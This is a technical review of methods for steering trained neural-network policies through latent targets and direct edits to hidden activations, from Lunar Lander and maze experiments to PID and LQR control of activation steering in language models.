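The usual activation function, ReLU, outputs $\max(0,a)$ for a unit whose weighted input is $a$. Suppose that $a=-2$ and that the target requires this unit to output 3. ReLU outputs 0 there and has a slope of 0, so the error is large but the derivative gives no clue about how to reduce it. ReLU also has a corner at 0, where its slope jumps. Remman and colleagues therefore trained their policies with other functions. Policy B uses Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small constant $\alpha$ and so keeps some slope, though it still has the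 corner. Policy A uses Mish,

$$\operatorname{Mish}(a)=a\tanh\!\left(\ln(1+e^{a})\right),$$

which is smooth everywhere.

A solver can still move in the wrong direction when the activation function is smooth. At $a=-2$, Mish has a value of about −0.25 and a slope of about −0.11, so a solver that follows the slope to raise the output towards 3 will lower $a$, moving away from the answer. Leaky ReLU at least has a positive slope there, so the solver would raise $a$. Either function must be chosen before training, so someone who receives a finished ReLU policy would have to solve the harder problem.

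COIN-OR's *Ipopt Documentation* recommends that the cost and constraints be twice continuously differentiable. Policy B doesn't meet this condition because Leaky ReLU has a corner. Remman and colleagues found that IPOPT could not reach a solution with the exact Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, but converged with BFGS, which estimates curvature from the changes in slope between successive steps. COIN-OR offers a limited-memory version of BFGS as a standard option. Remman and colleagues assume that their problem is close to ill-posed (an ill-posed problem has no proper minimum), but they did not investigate further.

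If the exact Hessian also failed for Policy A, the corners can't be the whole explanation, but the paper does not report this separately for the two policies. The cost function may also contribute. It uses an unsquared distance, which has a sharp point at the target and curvature that grows without limit nearby. Squaring the distance would remove the point without moving the minimum. Many different action sequences can also lead to the same final state, so the solver can change the actions in some directions without changing the cost. A small penalty on engine use would remove most of these directions.

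With BFGS, the solver converged to local minima, so the lander might be able to reach a target even if the solver fails to find a way there. A good starting guess helps. Salzmann and colleagues, for example, plan a path around an obstacle represented by a neural network. They first solve an easier problem without the network, then use that solution as the starting guess for the full problem. Remman and colleagues do not report how they chose their starting guess.

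### The same latent value in two different situations

A system with one position and one speed shows what a latent target leaves open. Let the position $p$ and speed $v$ both start at zero and change according to

$$p'=p+v,\qquad v'=v+u.$$

The frozen policy's only input is the latent value $h=p+v$, and the target is $h=5$ after two steps. The first action $u_0$ sets the speed, and the next step adds that speed to the position. The final state is therefore $p=u_0$ and $v=u_0+u_1$, which gives $h=2u_0+u_1$. Every pair of actions with $2u_0+u_1=5$ reaches the target exactly.

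Among these pairs, $(2,1)$ uses the least effort, measured by $u_0^2+u_1^2$, and ends at position 2 with speed 3. The pair $(5,-5)$ takes ten times the effort and ends at rest at position 5. The latent value is 5 in both cases, so the policy's next action is the same.

What happens after the handover depends on the rest of the state. Suppose the policy applies $u=5-h$. From rest at position 5, it applies zero and the system stays there. From position 2 with speed 3, it also applies zero at first, but the position then goes to 5, 8, 8, 5, 2 and 2 over the next six steps, at which point the speed is 3 again and the cycle repeats. A cost based only on $h$ rates the two plans equally, although one leaves the system at rest and the other starts an endless oscillation. Adding a preference for low effort would favor the plan that leads to the oscillation.

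The example also shows why the missing thruster noise matters. If the engine delivered 1.8 instead of 2 on the first step of the low-effort plan, the error of 0.2 would double in two steps, and the final latent value would be 4.6.

A real policy loses less information than this one. Policy A maps six flight variables to 64 activations, which is enough to give each flight state its own set of activations, so an exact match with $z^\ast$ could well mean that the lander had reached the state that produced $z^\ast$. But the optimiser only got close to its targets, and two quite different flight states may both produce activations close to $z^\ast$.

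### The four switches

Remman and colleagues switched each policy from failure to success, then did the reverse with the same pairs of episodes.

| Policy | Episode before the intervention | Target taken from | Reward without intervention | Reward with intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Falls and crashes | A landing | −115 | +241 |
| B | Hovers and never lands | A landing | −58 | +228 |
| A | Lands | The crash | +245 | −116 |
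| B | Lands | The hovering | +233 | −79 |

In the first switch, the planned actions begin by firing the main engine, which slows the fall. They also run the side thrusters at full power, which reduces the tilt. Remman and colleagues take this as support for their guess that tilt had separated the two episodes. More generally, they propose reading the planned actions as an explanation of the policy. The lander ended much closer to the target in latent space than it ever came during the failed episode.

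In policy B's failed episode, the lander instead hovered while its latent vector cycled through four separate regions of the map. The matching successful episode began nearby but never entered this cycle. After the planned actions, the lander came down safely.

The rewards cover the whole episode, including the part that the optimiser flew. Landing safely instead of crashing accounts for 200 of the 356 points gained in the first switch, and slower, more upright flight under the optimiser may account for some of the rest. Counting only the rewards earned after the handover would better measure the policy's own behaviour.

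The reverse switches show that the optimiser can follow a target in either direction, but a crash is weak evidence that a policy has changed its mode. The planned actions alone could crash the lander, and the paper does not say whether they or the policy controlled the engines at impact. The fourth switch is more convincing because the lander can hover indefinitely only if the policy keeps producing the cycle after the planned actions run out. The optimiser seems to have put the lander in a state from which the policy continued the cycle on its own.

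Four switches, built from two hand-picked pairs of episodes, don't establish a success rate. Remman and colleagues don't report how many pairs they tried or whether the same plans would work from slightly different starting states.

### Did the latent target matter?

A sceptic can describe all four results without mentioning latent space. The optimiser moved the lander into a better or worse state, and the policy then acted as it normally would from that state. In the first case the lander was falling and tilted, and the plan slowed it and turned it upright, as any competent pilot would have done.

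Better flights can be found without a latent target. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, Dong, Zhang and Feng (2025) looked for improved action sequences in Lunar Lander using only the reward. They recorded 20-step segments of flight from a policy trained with PPO. They then trained a second policy to earn more reward from the same starting states, penalizing each action's relative change to keep it close to the original. The second policy found at least one better sequence for 81% of the test segments, averaged over seven trials. Running the first policy again did better on 61% of them, so the segments were not hard to beat.

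This experiment doesn't test how a frozen policy behaves after a handover, because the second policy flew the whole segment. In a variant closer to shared control, the original policy had to act whenever the lander's sideways speed was low, and the new policy acted the rest of the time. The success rate dropped to 65%, barely above the 61% from rerunning the original policy. The comparison is rough, with only twelve test segments, but it suggests that finding actions that help a particular policy is a different, harder problem than finding better actions. The latent target is meant for that harder problem.

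The reply to the sceptic is that distance in latent space weights differences between states by how much they matter to the policy. For a state $x$ near the state $x^\ast$ that produced the target,

$$\lVert\pi_L(x)-\pi_L(x^\ast)\rVert^2\approx(x-x^\ast)^\top J^\top J\,(x-x^\ast).$$

An ordinary state-space target has the same form, but with a weight matrix chosen by the designer in place of $J^\top J$. The designer has to decide how many units of height are as bad as one radian of tilt. With a latent target, the network determines these trade-offs through $J$. In the two-step example, $J=(1,1)$, so the difference between the two final states, $(3,-3)$, has zero weight.

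Close to the target, then, the two sides disagree only about the weights. Steering to a latent target is a way of flying to a better state, and the question is whether the policy's weights select better states than a designer's would. The policy's weights are attractive if the policy takes over afterwards. A difference that the policy cannot detect will not alter its next action, so the optimiser need not spend fuel removing it.

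The weights measure how strongly a difference affects the latent vector, but many changes in that vector don't change the action. Much of the optimisation may therefore go into removing differences that have no effect on the action.

The weights also come from a policy that has just failed. If Policy A crashed because it had never learned to respond to a certain tilt at a certain speed, its latent vector may hardly register that tilt, and the latent distance will then underrate the error that needs correcting. The choice of episodes gives some reason to worry about this. Remman and colleagues picked a crash and a landing because they began close together in latent space, and the main difference between them was tilt, so a difference that decided the outcome barely changed the latent vector. The method relies on nearby vectors leading to different outcomes when it selects the episodes, but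 on nearby vectors leading to the same outcome when it steers to the target. Both may hold, since a falling lander could still either crash or land, and the outcome may be settled once it has begun to brake, but the paper doesn't test this.

A similar problem with distances arises in research on image classifiers. In *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) study methods that search a latent space for a small change to an image that would alter a model's prediction. They argue that the choice of distance determines whether the change is meaningful or merely fools the model, and that straight-line distance can lead to images unlike any real one. Steering the lander through its engines avoids unreal states, but the lander can still reach a state that is close to the target in the network's latent space and differs from it in some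 way that matters for landing.

Comparing the latent target with a state-space target would help to settle the dispute. The designer can record the state $x^\ast$ at the same moment as the target vector $z^\ast$. The same solver, with the same horizon and starting guess, could then minimise the distance to $x^\ast$ under a few reasonable choices of weights for the state variables, and the frozen policy could take over as before. If it landed just as often, the latent target would only save the designer from choosing those weights. If it landed less often, the policy's own learned weights would have contributed something. Remman and colleagues report no such comparison, and a causal claim about latent modes would need other control experiments too.

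### Later work

No published replication or direct extension of the lander study seems to exist. The first author's university page, NTNU's *Sindre Benjamin Remman*, lists his publications up to 2026, and the titles after the lander study suggest a different line of research. *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning-Controlled Mobile Robots using 2D LiDAR* (Remman and Lekkas, 2025) uses a genetic algorithm to arrange circles and rectangles around a wheeled robot controlled by deep reinforcement learning until the simulated laser readings make the policy give a specified command. That search also leaves the policy frozen, but it changes what the robot senses at one moment and has no latent target.

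Two other works use some of the same terms. *Behavioral Mode Discovery for Fine-tuning Multimodal Generative Policies* (2026) looks for behavioural modes in the random input of a pretrained generative policy. It trains a second policy to choose that input so that each value of a code leads to a recognisably different set of states. *Latent Jacobian Steer* (2026) works with pretrained humanoid controllers that take a latent command of 256 numbers. It searches for useful changes to the robot's 29 joint targets, then uses the controller's derivatives to find a latent command that would produce them. The lander study instead uses the derivatives of a hidden layer with respect to the state, and its optimiser bypasses the policy's output.

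*Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Model Behavior via Koopman with Control* (Redman, 2026) also studies LunarLander policies, trained with two reinforcement-learning algorithms, but without examining the network's internals. Redman fits a linear model, $y_{k+1}=Ay_k+Bu_k$, to recorded flights, where $y$ combines the current state with several earlier ones. The magnitude of the largest eigenvalue of $A$ indicates whether a disturbance dies away or grows. He suggests that falling, hovering and landing should each have a distinct pattern of eigenvalues, but he illustrates this with a sketch and measures only whole policies at different stages of training. If fits to separate stretches of flight did show such patterns, researchers could detect a change of mode by comparing the lander's motion before an intervention with its motion after the handover, without relying on the latent space in which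 the optimiser chose its target.

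## Setting a policy's hidden activations directly

In the lunar-lander study, the optimiser could change the policy's latent vector only by flying the lander into a different state. A researcher can instead write new values into a hidden layer and let the remaining layers compute the action from them. The new values may be constants, the old values plus a fixed vector, or activations copied from another run. Even when the edit is open-loop, the policy still responds to every new observation.

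In most experiments of this kind, researchers used no optimiser, choosing the layer by inspection and the size of the edit by trial and error. The results still matter for optimal control because they show which internal quantities of a reward-trained policy respond to an edit, and how predictably, and therefore what a controller could act on.

### Units that match a movement

An early method borrowed from neuroscience, where researchers pass a current through different parts of a primate's motor cortex to map which part evokes which movement. In *Human-AI Shared Control via Policy Dissection* (2022), Li, Peng and colleagues built a similar map for policies trained by reinforcement learning to drive a simulated car or make a simulated robot walk. The policies were ordinary layered networks that received measured quantities instead of images.

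The method first runs the frozen policy for five episodes and records the output of every hidden unit and physical quantities such as speed and yaw rate, the rate at which the body turns left or right. It then cuts each recording into overlapping windows and computes the strength of each frequency in each window. For each physical quantity, it selects the unit whose frequency pattern is closest to that quantity's, by squared difference averaged over the episodes. For example, if the yaw rate swings back and forth once a second, the chosen unit will tend to do the same.

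Frequencies alone do not reveal whether the unit rises when the quantity rises or when it falls. Li, Peng and colleagues therefore measure the phase difference $p$ between the two signals at the frequency they most strongly share, and compute

$$\rho = 1-\frac{2|p|}{\pi}.$$

When the signals are in step, $p=0$ and $\rho=1$, so a positive output from the unit should increase the quantity; when they are in exact opposition, $p=\pi$ and $\rho=-1$, so a positive output should reduce it. To steer, a person presses a key, which fixes the unit's output at $v=c\rho$ regardless of what earlier layers compute. This lasts for a set time or until the person presses another key. The researchers usually found the size $c$ by trying several values.

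They trained driving policies on 50 simulated roads with about two other cars each, then tested them on 20 new roads with about six cars each, as well as traffic cones and broken-down vehicles. Five licensed drivers supervised. These are the averages for the policy trained with PPO, where the cost counts collisions:

| Who controls the car | Episodes that reach the destination | Cost per episode | Steps with human input |
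|---|---|---|---|
| The policy alone | 75% | 3.37 | 0 |
| The policy, with a person taking over steering and throttle when necessary | 92% | 0.32 | 30.6 |
| The policy, with a person activating units when necessary | 95% | 0.05 | 2.6 |
| A person alone | 95% | 0.47 | 405.6 |

People who drove without any policy also reached the destination in 95% of episodes, so most of the improvement over the policy alone probably came from human judgement. The units made it easier for the person to intervene. Pressing keys took about a twelfth as many steps of human input as taking over the steering and throttle, with no loss of safety. The step count doesn't include attention, and someone who presses a key twice in an episode still has to watch the road throughout.

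The result was similar for a four-legged robot. Its policy had learned to walk forwards over rough ground using only sensors in the robot's own body, so it could not detect the trees in the test environment. On its own, the robot covered an average distance of 6.6 in the simulator's units. With a person steering it through the policy's hidden units for yaw and speed, it covered 16.9. A policy with vision, trained among the obstacles, covered 18.6.

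For another walking robot, a feedback controller, instead of a person, set the output of the yaw unit based on the error in heading. The robot followed a target heading about as accurately as it did through its own steering command. That policy had learned to obey turning commands during training, so it was likely to contain a unit for turning. More surprisingly, a two-legged robot trained only to walk forwards crouched, jumped or flipped backwards when several of its units were activated together, though this was only demonstrated, not measured.

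The main experiments don't compare the selected units with randomly chosen ones, so they show that the selected units can steer the policy, but not that frequency matching is a good way to select them. A unit might oscillate with the yaw rate only because it receives the yaw measurement, without influencing the turn. Later studies confirmed that changing a few activations can redirect a policy trained by reward. They also added control conditions and extended the finding to networks that process images, which Li, Peng and colleagues had not tested.

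### One activation in a maze

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues edited an image-processing network with 3.5 million weights that Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained with PPO to find cheese in randomly generated mazes. At each step, the policy receives a small colour image of the maze and either moves one square or stays put. During training, the cheese was always in the 5×5 block of squares at the top right, and the policy earned a reward of 10 for reaching it.

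When the cheese lies elsewhere, the policy sometimes walks past it towards the top-right corner. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which a policy remains competent in new conditions but pursues a goal its designers didn't intend. If the policy had simply failed to generalise, it would get lost in unfamiliar mazes. The reward did little to separate the two goals during training, because a policy that headed for the corner ended up close to the cheese anyway. Langosco and colleagues trained fifteen such networks, with cheese regions from 1×1 to 15×15. The two trained with the smallest regions never pursued cheese outside the top-right 5×5 block.

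Mini and colleagues ran the 5×5 policy in 5,239 mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the corner split at some square, which they call the decision square. The policy reached the cheese in about 71% of them. Three distances predicted the outcome with 82% accuracy: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese, and the number of steps between those two squares. The policy's choice therefore depends partly on the layout, although always predicting "cheese" would have been right about 71% of the time.

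A convolutional network like this one arranges a layer's activations in grids called channels, where each cell corresponds to a patch of the image. One layer about halfway through has 128 channels of 16×16 cells, or 32,768 activations. Mini and colleagues looked through these channels and found 11 with high values at the cheese's position.

To test whether the policy uses these channels, they replaced the activations in all 11 with those from a different maze. If the channels carry only the position of the cheese, a donor maze with cheese in the same place should leave the policy's choice unchanged. Across 200 mazes, the most probable action at the decision square changed in 11% of cases when the donor's cheese was in the same place, and in 40% when it was elsewhere. So the channels influence the policy mainly through the position of the cheese, but they carry other information too.

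A second test covered every open square of 30 mazes instead of only the decision squares, and the effect was much smaller. Action probabilities changed by 1.26% on average when the donor's cheese was at a random position and by 0.88% when it was at the same position. For 11 randomly chosen channels, the figures were 0.54% and 0.60%. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that these differences are smaller than their hypothesis predicts. Averaging over all squares may hide large changes at the few decision squares.

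Next, they manually set a single activation in channel 55, one of the cheese-tracking channels, to +5.5 at the cell corresponding to a chosen square. They had tuned this value on one maze. The policy often went to the chosen area and ignored the real cheese, even though they left the layer's other 32,767 activations unchanged.

To measure the effect, they removed the cheese from the mazes and targeted each open square in turn. They scored each attempt by the geometric mean of the probabilities of the actions $a_i$ along the shortest path to the target,

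$$P_{\text{path}}=\left(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1}\pi(a_i\mid s_i)\right)^{1/t},$$

where $t$ is the number of steps and $s_i$ the state at step $i$. On 13×13 mazes, the average was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone, and 0.695 when they set one activation in each of the 11 channels to +1.0. These are probabilities per step. A policy that took every correct step with probability 0.695 would follow a ten-step path without a mistake only 2.6% of the time, compared with 1.3% at 0.647, though it could still recover from a wrong step. Mini and colleagues state no such average for the unmodified policy, so the two figures compare the edits only with each other. A separate analysis did find that editing raised the probability at every distance from the policy's usual route.

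Retargeting worked less well in larger mazes and for squares far from the path between the starting point and the top-right corner. The policy sometimes failed to go to the target square after an edit, just as it sometimes failed to go to real cheese. Placing real cheese on the target square attracted the policy more strongly than any of the edits, which suggests that other parts of the network also track the cheese.

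Mini and colleagues also built two steering vectors at the same layer. The cheese vector is the activations for a maze with cheese minus those for the same maze without it. Subtracting this vector made moves towards the cheese much less likely at the decision squares of 100 mazes. For the top-right vector, they altered a maze so its reachable top-right point was higher up, then subtracted the original maze's activations from those of the altered maze. Adding this vector made moves towards the top-right corner more likely, and making both changes at once produced both effects.

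Neither vector worked in reverse. Adding the cheese vector did not make the policy seek cheese more often, and subtracting the top-right vector did not make it avoid the corner. These changes would have corrected the misgeneralisation, so the vectors could only push the policy further from its intended goal. The asymmetry is also a problem for controlling activations with a linear model, in which reversing an input reverses its effect.

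It is debatable whether any of these edits changed the policy's goal. Mini and colleagues describe the 11 channels as representing a goal. But subtracting the cheese vector usually had the same effect as removing the cheese from the image, and a vector computed in one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. This suggests that the edits change where the network locates the cheese, but not its tendency to approach cheese in some layouts and the corner in others. The top-right vector is a better candidate for a change of goal because it often worked in other mazes, although it was also computed from a change in the image.

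### Writing a route into a Sokoban policy

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) edited a policy's representations of what it will do later, which does not appear in the observation. The policy plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8×8 board. The player cannot pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

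The policy was trained on 250 million steps of play by model-free reinforcement learning, which gives it no explicit model for predicting the results of its actions. The network has three layers, each with a memory called the cell state that holds 32 numbers for every square of the board. Before each move, the network updates its cell states three times, and each update is called a tick.

Linear probes can decode two concepts from the 32 numbers at a square: the direction from which the player will next step onto it, and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Either label can also be "never". The labels depend on the rest of the episode, so Bush and colleagues could label the training data only after each episode had ended. Probes given the cell state predicted the labels far better than probes given only the board.

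Each probe has one vector $w_k$ per possible answer $k$. To make the network represent answer $k$ at the square $(x,y)$, Bush and colleagues add the vector to the cell state there:

$$g'_{x,y}=g_{x,y}+w_k .$$

They tested this on two types of level. Each level has a short solution, which the policy normally chooses, and a longer one. In the first type, the player can reach the area with the boxes by a short or a long route. In the second, the player can push one box to its target by a short or a long route. The researchers added the "never" vector to squares on the short route at every step. They also added a direction vector at the start of the long route until the player or the box had moved as directed. They counted a success only if the policy solved the level by the long route. Each type had 200 levels, made from 25 designs in eight orientations.

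The success rates depended on which layer they edited. As a control, they used vectors of similar length from untrained, randomly initialised probes:

| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's path, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Player's path, random probe | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random probe | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

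Each figure is an average over five probes. The trained probes gave similar results, but the random ones varied widely. For the player's path at layer 3, the random probes averaged 27.8% with a standard deviation of 37.9 percentage points, so at least one of the five must have succeeded on more than two-thirds of the levels. Disturbing the squares along the short route is apparently sometimes enough to divert the player, whatever the added vector represents. The box edits at layer 3 are the most convincing because random vectors almost never worked there.

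Bush and colleagues argue that these edits alter an internal plan rather than a reflex, which would be a learned rule linking the current board directly to the next move. Several results favour a plan. The direction vector marked only the beginning of the long route, but in the examples they show, the probes soon decoded a connected path along the rest of it, on unedited squares. In the box levels, moving towards a marked square is not enough, because the player has to walk round to the correct side of the box before pushing it.

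When the researchers made the player stand still for the first five steps of an episode, the network ran for 15 more ticks on an unchanged board, and the probes' readings became better predictions of the policy's later moves. A fixed reflex should not improve when the board stays the same. Saved copies of the network from early in training also suggest that the policy is more than a fixed reflex, because it began to solve more levels with extra time only once probes could read the two concepts well.

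The "never" vectors might act like walls, in which case a policy that had learned to walk round walls would take the long route without any plan. The gains from waiting are harder to explain this way, but the steering experiment alone does not rule out this explanation. The evidence that the policy evaluates plans and discards bad ones is also weaker, because it consists of selected examples. In one, the network marks a tempting route for a box, then replaces it with a longer route that works. Bush and colleagues report similar evidence from a different network design and game, and leave open whether an ordinary policy in an ordinary environment would learn to plan.

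### A policy that did not respond

Adding probe vectors does not steer every policy trained by reward. Preliminary experiments with Craftax, a two-dimensional survival game modelled on Minecraft, used a transformer with about five million weights, trained with PPO for a billion steps. The player gathers resources, makes tools and fights monsters, so the policy might represent which of these aims it is pursuing. Linear probes on its activations predicted the current aim accurately, but probes given only the observation were just as accurate, because the surroundings and inventory usually make it obvious what to do next. Adding the probe vectors to the activations did not make the policy pursue other aims.

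The Sokoban probes passed the comparison that the Craftax probes failed, so this comparison may be an easy way to predict whether steering will work. The Craftax policy may still represent its aims despite the failure. The network could store them in a form that linear probes cannot isolate, or the list of candidate aims could have been wrong.

Changing the weights was more successful. Copies of the policy fine-tuned for tasks such as hunting cows differed from the original in many weights, but transplanting between 500 and 50,000 of them into the original made it perform the new task as well as the fine-tuned copy. However, the policy was no longer frozen, and each task needed its own fine-tuning and set of weights. Transplanting weights looks more like strengthening particular habits than changing the target of a general goal-seeking process.

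### Transplanting a memory

In the cheese maze, an edit lasted only one step because the network recomputed its activations from each new image. A recurrent policy instead carries a hidden state from one step to the next, $h_{t+1}=f(h_t,o_t)$, where $o_t$ is the observation, so a single edit to this state at the start of an episode can affect the whole episode.

In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave recurrent policies repeated attempts at the same task. After each successful attempt, they returned the policy to the start but kept its hidden state, so it could use what it had learned. Once a policy had settled on a solution, its hidden state usually followed a closed loop. The researchers identify this loop as a limit cycle, an isolated closed path to which a system returns after a small disturbance. The loops appeared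 in several games and network designs, and in policies trained with both PPO and evolution strategies, which try random variations of the weights and move towards those that score best.

The stability of these loops makes small edits fade. Suppose two copies of a policy receive the same observations, and each step multiplies the difference between their hidden states by at most $\lambda<1$. After $T$ steps, the difference is at most $\lambda^T$ times its original size. With $\lambda=0.9$, that is about 12% after 20 steps. To have a lasting effect, an edit must change the policy's actions, and therefore its later observations, before it fades. Disturbances lasted longer in two games with moving enemies or fish, where the observations repeat less regularly.

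For their transplant, Li, Wu and colleagues used a policy that navigates 10×10 mazes while observing only the 3×3 area around it. They had trained it with evolution strategies to shorten its final route through each maze. They first looked for the parts of the hidden state related to the route, using canonical correlation analysis, which finds directions in one dataset that vary together with directions in another. The top ten pairs of directions all had correlations above 0.7. In a control with random hidden states that produced the same actions, the correlations dropped sharply after the third pair.

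The researchers then took a hidden state from a policy that had settled into its loop. They kept its components along the leading directions, randomised the rest and transplanted the result into a policy at the start of an episode. Policies without a transplant most often took about 250 steps to converge on a route, while those with one most often took about 50. When the researchers randomised only the leading components and kept the rest, the advantage disappeared.

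This is good causal evidence that the leading directions hold route information that the policy uses, though it comes from a single combination of task, network and training method. The transplant let the policy skip its search for the goal, but did not give it a different goal. The policy also behaved well even though the randomised components made the installed vector one that it had almost certainly never produced, so a target vector need not match a recorded one in every coordinate.

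### Hidden states as value gradients

Li, Wu and colleagues had to copy their hidden state from a successful run. If hidden states followed a known formula, a designer could calculate the hidden state instead of copying it. Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven (2026), in *Hidden States as Value Gradients*, propose such a formula, based on the co-state, a quantity from optimal control.

Let $V(x)$ be the lowest possible cost from state $x$ onwards. The co-state $\lambda$ (unrelated to the shrinking factor above) is the gradient $\nabla_xV$, so each of its entries gives the rate at which the remaining cost rises with one state variable. Pontryagin's minimum principle, a set of conditions that every optimal trajectory must meet, uses the co-state to choose the action. For dynamics $\dot x=f(x)+g(x)u$ and a running cost $q(x)+\tfrac12u^\top Ru$, the conditions include

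$$u=-R^{-1}g(x)^\top\lambda,\qquad \dot\lambda=-\nabla_xq-(\nabla_x\dot x)\,\lambda .$$

The second equation is affine in $\lambda$ (a linear term plus a term that does not contain $\lambda$). Several modern recurrent networks update their hidden states by a rule of the same form. Leeftink and colleagues prove that such a network can hold the co-state as $h=T\lambda$, where $T$ is a fixed matrix, and act optimally. The proof requires that the network observe the full state, start from the right value and have weights that match the terms of the control problem. Whether training produces such a network has to be tested by experiment.

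The experiment has to separate the co-state from the state. In a system with $\dot x=u$ and a running cost of $\tfrac12(x^2+u^2)$, the lowest remaining cost is $\tfrac12x^2$, so $\lambda=x$, and a network that merely tracked the position would seem to encode the co-state. Leeftink and colleagues therefore used a non-linear system, a simple model of a nerve cell's voltage. They calculated 500 optimal trajectories and found that a linear function of the true state explained 87% of the variance in the co-state. A hidden state counts as evidence only if it predicts the co-state better than this linear function does, after an adjustment for the states each policy visits.

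The researchers used PPO to train policies with six types of recurrent network. When trained with reward alone, only S6 clearly beat the baseline, explaining 91% of the variance. Among common types, the GRU matched the baseline at 87%, and the LSTM reached only 73%. The researchers then added a term to the training loss that pushes a linear function of the hidden state towards the gradient of the critic's value estimate. With this term, five of the six types beat the baseline, and the GRU did best, at 95%. The term also raised returns on two simulated humanoid robots.

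The training objective thus mattered more than the type of network. This is a problem for steering a finished policy, because we cannot assume that the hidden state of a policy trained on reward alone contains the co-state. Leeftink and colleagues also only decoded the co-state, and did not write a different one into a policy and observe the response.

If the correspondence held exactly, a designer could calculate the co-state for a new cost $q$, multiply it by $T$ and write the result into the hidden state. The policy's output layer would then give the best action for the new cost. But the network's update rule would still contain the gradient of the old cost, so the hidden state would start drifting back at the next step. The designer would have to keep measuring the state and writing a new value as the system ran.

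## Correcting hidden activations with feedback control

A controller can use feedback to correct a network's hidden activations between layers or between decisions in an episode. Between layers, it measures the activations after one layer and corrects them before the next. Between decisions, it measures what the robot has just done and changes how strongly it edits the network at the next decision. The network's weights determine how an edit affects later layers, but its effect on what the robot does also depends on friction and contact in the outside world.

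The experiments below steered language models, which learn mainly by predicting text, and robot policies that learned from demonstrations. Some of the language models were chat models, whose training often ends with reinforcement learning from human ratings, but no experiment steered a control policy trained by reward.

### Steering vectors as proportional control

We can treat one decision as a control problem by letting the layer number $k$ be time, the activations after layer $k$ be the state, and the vector $u(k)$ added there be the control input. A fixed steering vector adds the same amount to the activations for every observation. Suppose a feature's target strength is 4 and the vector adds 2. A feature that starts at 2 reaches the target, but one that starts at 4 overshoots to 6. If the next two layers each multiply this excess of 2 by 1.5, it grows to 4.5.

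Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, interpret such vectors as the simplest part of a PID controller, a standard industrial feedback rule whose initials stand for proportional, integral and derivative. Their steering vector at layer $k$ is

$$u(k)=K_p\,r(k)+K_i\,\bigl[r(0)+r(1)+\dots+r(k-1)\bigr]+K_d\,\bigl[r(k)-r(k-1)\bigr].$$

Here $r(k)$ is the usual difference of means at layer $k$, treated as an error. Ordinary steering vectors use only the proportional term, $K_p\,r(k)$. The integral term adds up the errors from earlier layers, and the derivative term responds to the change in error since the previous layer.

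Nguyen and colleagues show that the average error $e$ approximately follows

$$e(k+1)=A\,e(k)-A\,u(k)+w,$$

where $A$ is the average derivative of the layer and $w$ is a disturbance that collects, among other things, differences between prompts. In one dimension, take $A=1$, $w=1$ and $K_p=\tfrac12$. At an error of 2, the correction is 1, which the disturbance exactly replaces, so the error stays at 2 through every remaining layer. In general it settles at $w/K_p$. A larger gain reduces this leftover error, but above $K_p=1$ the error swings from side to side of its final value, and above 2 the swings grow.

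The integral term removes the leftover error because it keeps growing as long as the error is positive. With $K_i=\tfrac14$, the error in this example runs 2, 2, 1.5, 0.75, 0, −0.56, −0.84 before it turns back towards zero. It overshoots because the accumulated sum is still positive when the error reaches zero. The derivative term makes the correction smaller while the error is falling, which reduces the overshoot. No choice of gains can cancel a disturbance in a direction that the added vector cannot influence.

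Nguyen and colleagues observed the same pattern in a randomly initialised network with 150 layers and in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a chat model. Proportional control left a constant error, adding the integral term removed this error after a large overshoot, and adding the derivative term reduced the overshoot. In their toxicity test on 1,000 prompts, PID steering reduced the share of toxic continuations from 4.17% to 0.51% in Gemma2-2B and from 5.80% to 0.72% in Llama3-8B. The closest proportional method reached 0.68% and 1.21%, and these differences from PID steering are no larger than the variation between runs.

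This method uses feedback only when computing the steering vectors. In the sequential version, Nguyen and colleagues steer one layer, recompute the average activations at the next, and use the remaining difference to build the next vector. The vectors therefore account for earlier corrections to the average training prompt. At run time, every new prompt receives the same vectors, even if it already has the desired feature at full strength. For this reason, Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026) describe PID steering as effectively open-loop in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*.

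### Planning through the layers with LQR

A PID controller responds to present and past errors without predicting what later layers will do to a correction. The linear quadratic regulator makes that prediction. It assumes that the error $z_k$ changes linearly,

$$z_{k+1}=A_kz_k+B_ku_k,$$

and minimises a quadratic cost,

$$z_T^\top Q_Tz_T+\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}\left(z_k^\top Q_kz_k+u_k^\top R_ku_k\right).$$

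The matrices $Q_k$ set the price of errors, and the matrices $R_k$ set the price of corrections.

The solution works backwards from the last layer. Suppose the lowest cost still to come from layer $k+1$ has the form $z^\top S_{k+1}z$, which holds at the end with $S_T=Q_T$. At layer $k$, the controller has to minimise

$$z_k^\top Q_kz_k+u_k^\top R_ku_k+(A_kz_k+B_ku_k)^\top S_{k+1}(A_kz_k+B_ku_k).$$

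Setting the derivative with respect to $u_k$ to zero gives the feedback rule

$$u_k=-K_kz_k,\qquad K_k=\left(R_k+B_k^\top S_{k+1}B_k\right)^{-1}B_k^\top S_{k+1}A_k .$$

Putting this rule back into the cost gives another quadratic, with

$$S_k=Q_k+A_k^\top S_{k+1}A_k-A_k^\top S_{k+1}B_kK_k .$$

This backward calculation is the Riccati recursion. The matrix $S_{k+1}$ measures how heavily each kind of error will be penalized once the later layers have transformed it, so the gain $K_k$ accounts for those layers' effects.

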